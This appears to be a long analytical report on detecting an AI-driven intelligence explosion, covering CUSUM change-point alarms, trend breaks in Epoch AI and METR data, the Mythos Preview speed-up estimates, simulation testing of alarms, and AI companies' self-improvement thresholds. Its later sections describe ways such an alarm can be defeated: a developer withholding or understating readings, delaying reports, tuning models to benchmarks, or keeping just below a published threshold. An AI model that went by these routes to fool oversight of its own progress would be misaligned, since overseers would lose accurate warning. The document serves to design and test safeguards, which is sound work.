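The statistician E. S. Page published such a method in 1954, for noticing when a factory's output starts to go wrong. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose an analyst measures the pace once a quarter, as a multiple of its baseline, and wants to know as soon as possible when it doubles from 1 to 2. Each quarter, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Subtract 1.5, the midpoint between the old pace and the new one, from the reading.
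2. Add the result to a running total.
3. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Sound the alarm if the total exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

In the following invented example, the pace doubles at the start of quarter 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, and the limit is 2.0.

| Quarter | Measured pace | Minus 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
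| 3 | 2.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | +1.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | +0.3 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.9 | +1.4 | 3.0 (alarm) |

While the true pace is 1, each reading lowers the total by 0.5 on average, and the resets keep it near zero. Without the resets, ten years at that pace would leave the total at about −20. If the true pace then doubled, the total would take another ten years to return to zero.

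A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays correct ones. The standard approximation for the delay is

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{mean time between false alarms})}{\text{information per observation}}$$

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the information per observation is the squared change in pace divided by 2σ². Here the change is 1, so the information is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 0.5 when σ is 1.0. One false alarm in ten years means one in 40 quarters, and ln 40 is 3.7. Dividing 3.7 by the information per observation gives a delay of about 2 quarters when σ is 0.5 and about 7 when σ is 1.0.

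The formula is an approximation that works best when false alarms are extremely rare, and it overestimates the delays here. A closer calculation gives 1.7 quarters at a noise of 0.5 and 4.5 quarters at a noise of 1.0. By either calculation, reducing the noise helps more than tolerating extra false alarms. At a noise of 1.0, allowing a false alarm every 10 years instead of every 40 shortens the delay from 6.9 quarters to 4.5. Halving the noise then shortens it to 1.7.

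In the central case of the full-automation model, 7.6 months pass between a twofold and a tenfold speed-up. A delay of 1.7 quarters uses up about five of those months. A delay of 4.5 quarters is nearly six months longer than the whole interval, and the rough formula gives an even longer delay of 7 quarters.

This comparison makes CUSUM look a bit worse than it is, because it assumes that the pace jumps to 2 and stays there. In the full-automation model the pace keeps rising, so each quarter adds more to the total than the last. If the pace is 1 at full automation and the noise happens to cancel out, the alarm sounds after 12 months with noise of 0.5, five months before the tenfold speed-up. With noise of 1.0 it sounds after 15 months, two months before the speed-up.

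The real noise probably lies between these two values. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval six points wide. If that is a 90% interval, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.6 points. The best score on the index has recently risen by about 3.9 points a quarter, so the noise in a quarterly reading of the pace would be about 0.7 times the expected gain. Monthly readings would be noisier, because the same error would be twice the expected gain for a month. But overestimating one model makes the current gain look too large and the next one too small, so these errors mostly cancel in a running total.

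### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI has looked for past changes of pace with a different method, which uses the whole record at once. It fitted two straight lines, meeting at a break date, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new high on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. Out of 5,000 candidate break dates, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a 1.85-fold speed-up, which Epoch AI's summary gives as 90%. The index is based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes nothing about how capabilities change over time, so straight lines are not built into the scores.

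The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the statistical criterion. The size and date are much less certain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines would also fit a gradual acceleration better than one line does, and Epoch AI did not compare them with a smooth curve. These estimates are worth repeating because Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*.

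METR's time horizon shows a similar break. Epoch AI dates it to October 2024 and estimates a speed-up of 40%. *METR Time Horizons* describes a larger change, from doubling every seven months to doubling every three and a half in 2024–25, and considers whether progress might return to the old rate once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. It had not done so by November 2026, when the horizon was still doubling almost as fast.

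The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect it. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with task difficulty, which would arise if METR hired stronger experts for the harder tasks.

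The usual explanation for the 2024 break is reasoning models and the new training methods behind them, but the dates match only roughly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after Epoch AI's interval for the break had ended. The mismatch may arise because reasoning models also brought a one-off jump, which Epoch AI found alongside their steeper trend. A fit made of two lines that have to meet cannot show a jump, so the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher scores. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also favours new training methods as the cause, and suggests that the break in METR's data could be as late as mid-2024.

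A CUSUM alarm with a limit of 2.0, applied to Epoch AI's scores, would have sounded in December 2024, eight months after the estimated break. This calculation uses the best score at the end of each quarter and a baseline of 8.3 points a year. In the four quarters of 2024, the pace was 0.4, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.8 times the baseline, and the running total was 0, 1.3, 1.7 and 3.0. The total passed the limit when OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December. An analyst at the time would have had fewer benchmark scores and a less certain baseline, so the alarm could easily have come later.

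This alarm would have been false as a warning of an intelligence explosion, because no tenfold speed-up followed within 12 months, or in the nearly two years since. The measurement would still have been right, because progress had accelerated. A second condition, requiring AI to be the cause of the acceleration, would have prevented the alarm, since AI agents were then too weak to speed up research much.

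### How the choice of break changed the estimate for Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic began testing whether its models were improving faster, starting with Claude Mythos Preview. It used its own version of Epoch AI's index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The test compared the pace of improvement before and after a break, and Anthropic tried placing the break at each of the three previous models. Depending on the break, the later pace was between 1.86 and about 4.3 times the earlier one.

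*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two extremes:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one model barely changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only two months afterwards. If its score were three points too high, the error would add about 18 points a year to the slope, or 1.1 to the speed-up. With the break at Opus 4.5, the same error would have less than half the effect, because the line covers more than four months and includes another model. An error of three points is quite possible, since Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

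An analyst who chooses the break date after looking at the data will usually overestimate the speed-up. Suppose the pace has not changed, and three candidate dates give independent estimates of the ratio of new pace to old, which average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of the three will average about 1.4, so an analyst who reports only that one will tend to find an acceleration where none exists. In practice the estimates share data, which makes the bias smaller, but it grows again when a computer tries thousands of dates. The analyst can also add to the bias by deciding to test after a surprisingly good model comes out.

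The simplest remedy is to choose the date of the break in advance, using something other than the scores. For example, a company could use the date its researchers first got access to a new model, plus a fixed delay for that model's help to affect the next one. If nobody knows where to put the break, the analyst can correct for the search by simulation. The analyst generates thousands of artificial histories with a constant pace and the same release dates and measurement errors as the real one, then runs the full search on each. If 5% of them produce a speed-up of 2.5 or more, a real estimate of 2 is weak evidence. CUSUM needs no separate correction, because its resets amount to a search over possible starting dates, and its false alarm rate already accounts for that search.

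Anthropic recalculated the index using only the data available at each earlier release, to see whether every model had looked like a break when it was new. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the result depended on them. The upward bend remained in these checks, but its size varied a lot. Reporting all three breaks was also good practice, because a single figure would have hidden the uncertainty.

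The strongest check is to wait for new models. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This suggests that some of the gain was specific to Mythos Preview, perhaps because of its size. Leaks described Mythos Preview as the first of a new tier of models larger than Opus. The speed-up could still be real, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not set a new high.

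A one-off gain of this type needs a statistical model that allows a jump as well as a change of slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user, fitted one to the longer series of Anthropic models that METR published in November. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, compared with METR's estimate of about 2. This is a quick reanalysis of a graph, and dprkay still thinks the current speed-up is about 2. But the distinction between a jump and a steeper slope matters for an alarm, because a jump brings future capabilities forward once, by a few months, while a steeper slope brings them forward by more each year.

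### Separating AI's contribution from other causes

Even a well-measured acceleration can come from more compute, methods that people invented, or tuning models to the benchmarks. Each cause leaves somewhat different evidence.

Compute is the easiest factor to account for if the company discloses how much it used. Comparing models that share a design but differ in training compute shows how much capability rises with compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this comparison within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, at about the same rate in both families. An analyst can then subtract the effect of compute from the overall trend. The remainder is improvement in algorithms, which has about the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.5 each year.

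Suppose training compute had also been growing fourfold a year. Total progress, measured in logarithms, is then ln 3.5 + ln 4, or 2.64 a year. If compute growth rises to eightfold a year, total progress rises to 3.33, which is only 1.26 times as fast. For compute alone to double the pace, it would have to grow 56-fold a year. Faster growth in training compute is therefore unlikely to explain a lasting doubling, though a single very large training run could explain a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites an outside guess that would put Mythos Preview's training compute roughly on the industry's long-run trend, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it was on the company's own trend.

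New methods are harder to separate from AI assistance because both improve algorithms, but comparing companies can help. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) argued in a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 break was mainly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025. That break was about the same size, a roughly twofold increase followed by another straight line. It might therefore reflect the same gain from reasoning training, a year later, rather than the effect of AI agents on research.

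A new method is a serious alternative explanation for the break. If a method caused it, the pace should have risen once and then stayed steady. If AI assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as AI takes over more research, and other companies with equally good agents should speed up too. A year of noisy data is too little to tell which explanation is right. A company could find out sooner by training small models with and without each new method to measure how much of the gain comes from the method. It would still need to check whether AI helped invent the method.

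When Anthropic asked the researchers behind the advances in Mythos Preview about AI's role, they said they had made the advances without significant help from it. Outsiders can't easily check these answers because the details are secret. Interviews about major advances may also leave out the many small tasks that AI speeds up. But people can also overestimate AI's contribution. When Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, each contribution proved smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had specified.

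The order of events is also evidence about what caused an acceleration. Mythos Preview cannot have sped up its own development, so any help from AI came from earlier, weaker models. An acceleration that starts before capable agents are in use must have another cause.

Benchmark tuning should raise scores most on tests that a company uses during development. The remedy is to compare those scores with results on tests the company has never seen. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Mythos Preview close to the trend on the public index but well ahead on Anthropic's version. Tuning would produce this gap, though Anthropic's harder internal tests might also register gains that public ones miss. Epoch AI's study of four capability measures raises a similar doubt. The three measures that accelerated lean heavily on mathematics and programming,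 which companies have deliberately targeted. The fourth, WeirdML, did not accelerate. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. However, WeirdML's public record before reasoning models covers only about a year, so it could have missed a real change.

Once these checks are done, it is tempting to credit AI with whatever acceleration is left. That would be a mistake, because the remainder also contains every cause that nobody thought of. It is safer to estimate AI's effect separately, from trials and staff uplift, and see whether the two figures agree. This requires one more correction, for the compute that researchers use in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the full form of Redwood Research's formula, in which experimental compute can vary too. Software progress is then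 proportional to

$$L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

where L is research labour, including the work of AI, and K is the compute for experiments.

Suppose the overall pace has doubled while growth in training compute has risen from fourfold to eightfold a year. Continuing the earlier example, algorithms must then be improving about 2.6 times as fast as before. If researchers also have twice as much experimental compute as the old trend would have given them, that explains a factor of $2^{0.45}$, or 1.37. The remaining factor of 1.87 must come from labour, which requires an uplift of about 3.1. If trials find an uplift near 3, AI assistance is enough to explain that factor. If they find 1.5, AI assistance explains a factor of only 1.25, and new methods or tuning probably account for much of the rest.

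Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If Anthropic did so, AI's share of its acceleration falls from METR's tentative 80% to below half. This accounting is somewhat debatable, because the extra compute would not have been worth buying without AI. But counting the compute separately is right for judging whether software alone could cause an explosion.

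## Testing an alarm for an event that has never happened

By Campbell Harvey's count, the yield curve inverted before all eight US recessions since 1968, but even a perfect record proves little when it is this short. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give the relevant formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. It works equally well for an alarm that has missed nothing. If the true hit rate is h and the events are independent, the chance of eight hits in eight events is $h^8$. The lower 95% confidence limit is the hit rate at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

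$$h^8 = 0.05, \qquad h = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$$

The true hit rate could therefore be as low as about 69%. Showing that it exceeds 90% would take 29 hits in a row, or about 210 years of data if recessions continued at their rate since 1968. BMO's longer count, with seven hits in nine recessions, gives a lower limit of 45%.

No intelligence explosion has ever happened, so nobody can use past data to estimate an alarm's hit rate, meaning the share of explosions it would catch. But past data can show how often the alarm gives a false alarm, and simulations can show which kinds of explosion it would catch.

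### Counting false alarms in past data

To measure false alarms, a tester picks a past date, such as January 2023, and gives the alarm only the data published by then. If the alarm uses a capabilities index, the tester re-estimates the whole index from the benchmark scores available at the time. The tester notes whether the alarm sounds, adds the next month's data, and repeats this up to the present.

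Recent months can't be counted as quiet yet, because an explosion could still follow them. If an alarm is correct when an explosion follows within 12 months, then in December 2026 nobody can be sure that any month after December 2025 was quiet. Anthropic's figures for research done with only high-level supervision start in March 2026, so one of the most useful indicators has no confirmed quiet months.

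Short records are also weak evidence about false alarms. An alarm that sounds once in 16 quiet quarters could have a true false alarm rate as high as 26% a quarter, or about one a year. If the operator promises an average of no more than one false alarm every two years, the expected number over four years is at most two. An alarm that just meets this limit would produce six or more false alarms in that time less than 2% of the time, so six would be a good reason to reject it, but it would produce five or more about 5% of the time. The test can therefore rule out very bad alarms, but passing it doesn't show that an alarm is good.

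A larger problem is that the past differs from the period the alarm is for. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that testing its growth model on earlier data is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Similarly, an alarm that does not go off on data from 2022, when people did the research, may behave quite differently when AI does most of it.

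### Simulating explosions

Public health researchers had a similar problem with bioterrorism alarms. Nordin, Goodman and colleagues (2005), in *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance*, added patients from an imaginary anthrax release in a shopping mall to a year of real records from clinics around Minneapolis. They simulated 1,000 attacks at each of several infection rates and ran a working surveillance system on the results. When 40% of the mall's visitors were infected, the system detected every attack by day 8. At 20%, it detected 845 attacks with a strict threshold and 926 with a lenient one. At 4%, it detected only 7 with the strict threshold and 57 with the lenient one.

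The system's hit rate also depended on the background level of illness. At an infection rate of 16%, it caught 87% of attacks in summer but only 53% in winter, when respiratory illness is more common. An AI alarm's hit rate will vary with conditions too.

A simulation for AI could follow the same approach:

1. Choose a growth model and draw its parameters from their plausible ranges.
2. Calculate the true pace of progress for each month.
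3. Convert the pace into the readings an operator would receive, with realistic measurement errors, release dates and delays.
4. Run the alarm, and count a hit only if it leaves enough time for the planned response.

The tester would repeat this thousands of times for each model. The next table shows the CUSUM alarm's results without measurement error. This alarm adds up evidence of a faster pace each quarter, and its limit is 2.0, as before. Month 0 is the start of full automation. Five of the six histories come from the full-automation model. In the sixth, the pace can change only once every three months, following Ord's point that AI improves in steps.

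| Simulated history | Alarm sounds | Tenfold speed-up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 3.21 | Month 6 | Month 5.1 | None |
| r = 1.9 | Month 9 | Month 8.7 | None |
| r = 1.39, in three-month steps | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
| r = 1.39 | Month 15 | Month 17.1 | 2 months |
| r = 1.2 | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| r = 1.07 | Month 54 | Month 85 | 31 months |

The alarm catches three of the six explosions if any warning counts, and two if the response takes three months. A tester could get almost any overall hit rate by including more slow histories or more fast ones, so it is better to report the hit rate for each growth model separately. An alarm that usually misses explosions at r = 1.2, which leave plenty of time for detection, should be rejected. Missing them at r = 3.21 is more acceptable, but then any precaution against such a fast explosion has to be in place beforehand.

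The simulations should also include histories in which automation is high but no explosion follows. METR's model is useful here. It assumes that people work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so if AI does a share f of the tasks, effective labour is 1/(1 − f) times human labour. Raising f from 50% to 99% therefore multiplies effective labour by 50. But the exponent on labour is at most 0.35, so software progress speeds up by a factor of at most $50^{0.35}$, or about 4, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. In most of the 40 histories METR plots, automation reaches 99% by the early to mid 2030s, yet software improves more slowly than exponentially. An alarm that sounds about as often in these histories as in those with an explosion is detecting automation rather than acceleration, and should fail the test.

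Other models add different bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model includes tasks that only people can do, and it can produce histories both with and without an explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds the compute for experiments constant while AI labour grows.

To compare several alarms fairly, the tester should first set them all to the same false alarm rate. Otherwise the alarm with the loosest threshold could score best simply because it sounds more often. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) compared six methods for detecting disease outbreaks at the same false alarm rate.

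An alarm's hit rate in simulation still depends on assumptions that can change quickly. When AI Futures (2025) updated its model, it forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, partly because it expected smaller speed-ups before that point. An alarm tuned to the old model might perform quite differently on the new one.

### Withholding, altering and delaying the data

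An alarm that does well in simulations with complete and honestly reported data may fail when data are missing or falsified. The tester should therefore rerun the simulations with these faults added.

The first test is to remove each indicator in turn, then each company, and check whether the alarm still goes off. Nordin and colleagues found that detection depends heavily on coverage. With records for 9% of the local population, their system caught every attack by day 8 when the infection rate was 40%. With records for 36%, it did so when the rate was only 10%. Coverage may matter even more for AI, because rapid acceleration could begin inside a single company. An alarm should fail this test if that company could silence it by no longer reporting.

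Next, the tester alters the readings. If a company in the central case starts to understate its pace by a quarter after full automation, the CUSUM alarm sounds in month 18 instead of month 15, almost a month after the tenfold speed-up. The tester should also raise some readings, as a company might by tuning its models to benchmarks, and check that this doesn't cause a false alarm.

Delays are simpler to test. If every reading arrives three months late, the central case again becomes a miss, while the alarm at r = 1.2 still leaves four months. Companies' reporting deadline should be the longest delay that still leaves enough time for the planned response. If companies can't meet that deadline, the alarm isn't usable for that response.

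These tests leave out the people who have to interpret the readings. Physicists at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, found a way to include them. *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* describes how the physicists put a known number of artificial signals through the system and counted how many it detected. Some of the signals moved the detector's mirrors, which tested the equipment as well as the analysis. In a later exercise, described in *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), the organisers secretly inserted a small number of signals, possibly none, and told the analysts only after they had finished searching.

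An independent group could do the same with an AI alarm by giving its staff invented company reports, some with an acceleration and some without. The reports without one are needed because people who know that something is hidden will keep looking until they find it. The exercise would also show how long a committee takes to decide. It should use a separate copy of the data so that nobody mistakes the drill for a real emergency.

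### Overfitting and publishing the rule first

A designer who chooses the components, threshold and averaging window by checking them against the same few events will probably overfit, producing a rule that fits accidents of the past that won't recur. Suppose each of the three choices has ten options, making 1,000 possible rules, and every rule is worthless, with a 50% chance of being right about any one event. About four of them (1,000/2⁸ ≈ 3.9) will still have a perfect record on eight events, and the designer will naturally choose one of those. Michaillat's search for recession rules, which found more than two million with perfect records, had this problem on a much larger scale.

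An alarm for rapid AI-driven acceleration can't be overfitted to past cases, because there are none, but it can be overfitted to past false alarms. For example, an alarm that went off only when AI was the cause of a speed-up would not have gone off during the AI speed-up of 2024. But anyone who adds that requirement now already knows about 2024, so that year is no longer a fair test of the alarm.

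A designer can also overfit an alarm to simulations. To guard against this, the designer can tune the alarm on some growth models and have another team test it on models the designer has not seen. If the alarm catches most explosions in the first set but few in the second, it has been overfitted to the particular equations in the first set.

For real data, the operator should publish the full rule before the readings arrive, including the components and their versions, weights, threshold, averaging window, rounding, treatment of missing data, and the period within which an explosion must follow an alarm. The operator should also disclose how many other rules it tried. Whenever it changes the rule, the record should restart from zero.

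Publishing an alarm's details in advance makes it easier for a company to stay just below the threshold. To make this harder, the operator could keep some test questions secret and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the questions. The threshold should stay public, because otherwise the operator could move it after seeing the data.

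### Asking forecasters in advance

Forecasters can provide another estimate of the hit rate by answering conditional questions. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the alarm will sound next year. They put the chance of an explosion within the following year at 30% if it sounds and 4% if it does not. The overall chance of an explosion is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4%, or 9.2%. The alarm would have sounded in 6 of those 9.2 percentage points, which implies a hit rate of 65%. The same forecasts imply a false alarm rate of 15%.

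These figures are opinions, but they are useful for checking the simulations. If the simulated hit rate is 95% and the forecasters' answers imply 40%, someone should find out which bottleneck or data problem the simulations left out. If forecasters would give the same probability of rapid acceleration whether or not the alarm sounded, they consider the alarm uninformative, and it is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

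Track records offer little guidance on how far to trust forecasters. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Asking forecasters shorter-term questions would help, such as whether software progress will be at least 50% faster six months after AI is doing a given share of research. Forecasters who do badly on those questions deserve less weight on the larger one.

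### Whether new data can settle the disagreement

All of this assumes that people will agree on what the readings mean, which *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt. The report, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on a July 2025 workshop with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants with strong opinions mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Both groups held assumptions that they could use to explain away contrary evidence.

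For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict rapid improvement once it is fixed. If AI automates more research tasks, the person who expects fast progress sees the feedback loop getting stronger, while the person who expects slow progress replies that those were the easy tasks and that AI will soon reach the hard ones. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

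More data of the same kind may not settle whether r is above 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that additional labour can make up for a shortage of compute in AI research under its baseline model, but not under a model that accounts for the size of frontier experiments. So people can accept the same figures and still disagree about r. Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

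The objection is strongest against indicators that every view expects to rise. Toner and colleagues describe four models of how automation might proceed, and they differ more in what happens later:

| Model | Work left for people | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Almost none | Keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | Less and less | Levels off because research yields too little |
| Amdahl's law | The same hard tasks as before | Limited by those tasks |
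| Expanding pie | New tasks that AI cannot yet do | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But all four models allow for that much automation, so a better test is whether the pace of progress keeps rising once automation is high. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the *AI 2027* forecasters say they expect rapid acceleration around the time that AI automates AI research. If AI did nearly all the research for a year and the pace did not rise, that would be strong evidence against their forecast. Four consecutive quarters of rising pace, after corrections for compute and new methods, would be evidence against the fizzle and Amdahl's law models.

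Tracking the work left for people would help to distinguish those two models from the expanding pie. Each quarter, a company could list the tasks its researchers do and mark the new ones. Toner and colleagues also suggest watching how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting research strategy. Shrinking intervals between these stages would favour an explosion, while a long halt would favour Amdahl's law. However, evidence about the last stage may arrive only shortly before full automation.

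Experiments could distinguish between the views earlier. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as many useful discoveries, it would be hard to argue that compute is the main bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill do not expect such experiments to settle everything, partly because testing at full scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run.

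The operator should ask sceptics and believers to state beforehand how probable a result is under each model, so that neither side can reinterpret it afterwards. Suppose they agree that a certain result has a 60% chance if an explosion is coming and a 15% chance otherwise. Observing it multiplies the odds of an explosion by four. Three independent results of this strength would raise a sceptic's probability of an explosion from 5% to 77% and a believer's from 50% to 98%. If the two sides can't agree on the chances of a result, they have at least found the assumption they disagree about.

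The most decisive evidence may come too late. Suppose full automation immediately makes progress four times as fast. In the central case, where r is 1.39, the speed-up factor rises above 8 within two and a half months. If limited compute reduces r to 0.46, the factor falls to 2 in the same time. Hardly anyone could dismiss a difference that large, but by then the tenfold speed-up would be less than two weeks away in the central case. An alarm meant to leave time for a response therefore has to sound while informed people still disagree about whether it is right.

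## How AI companies' own thresholds have worked

An alarm for AI-driven acceleration had its first real test in 2026. Anthropic had committed in writing to a threshold set at a doubling of its pace of progress. Its measurements then came very close to that threshold, and informed people disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same danger, but they define it differently.

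### Three definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is that AI models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

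In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, which together give ninefold progress. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, giving 81-fold progress. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the pace, so staff uplift needs to be converted into its effect on the pace of progress before it is compared with the threshold.

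The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have helped them in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can make a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

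One threshold in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Another applies when AI can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. The next table compares the companies' acceleration thresholds.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI ("Critical"), April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
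|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | A model generation takes a fifth of the time for several months, or a superhuman research agent exists | AI makes progress substantially faster |
| **Baseline** | The fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, and the pace expected without AI | 2024 | Historical rates |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
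| **What follows** | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay only in some competitive situations | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a documented argument that large-scale internal use is safe |

Anthropic's baseline is the hardest of these to beat because it uses the fastest earlier pace, which prevents a company from reporting a larger speedup by choosing a slower period. For example, Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up 1.85-fold in 2024, when reasoning models were arriving. A company that is now 1.9 times as fast as it was after that change could report a factor of about 3.5 by using its pace before the change as the baseline.

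OpenAI's fivefold criterion would probably come too late to be a warning. In the central case of the full-automation model, the pace reaches five times its starting value in month 15. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would confirm the criterion in month 18, about a month after the tenfold speed-up. OpenAI's framework labels the fivefold criterion a lagging indicator and relies on the superhuman research agent as the leading one, but that leading indicator is too vague to check. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling such an agent apart from current models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

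The companies also differ in what they promise to do. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite made such commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If all competitors with such models have strong precautions, it also promises to match them. Crossing the threshold therefore does not by itself require Anthropic to delay development. Anthropic argues, with some force, that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful set the pace.

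OpenAI has not yet specified what it would require at the Critical level, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. Its halt sounds much stricter, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would last a week or a year. A company facing a halt of unknown length has a strong motive to decide that it has not reached Critical.

### How Anthropic approached a factor of 2

Anthropic changed its threshold several times before coming near it. According to the policy's changelog, in October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then reworded the research threshold on 2 April and again on 8 July.

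Since the July change, Anthropic's threshold has compared the pace of progress with the earlier pace, rather than with what the pace would have been without AI. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, and AI doubles it back to where it was. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue and the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is defensible, since a feedback loop that only offsets diminishing returns does not produce an explosion. The change also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic introduced it while its measured pace was already rising.

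METR had by then criticised the evidence in Anthropic's first risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR that the model was not capable enough.

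Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview in April had already given speed-ups on both sides of 2, depending on the choice of break date.

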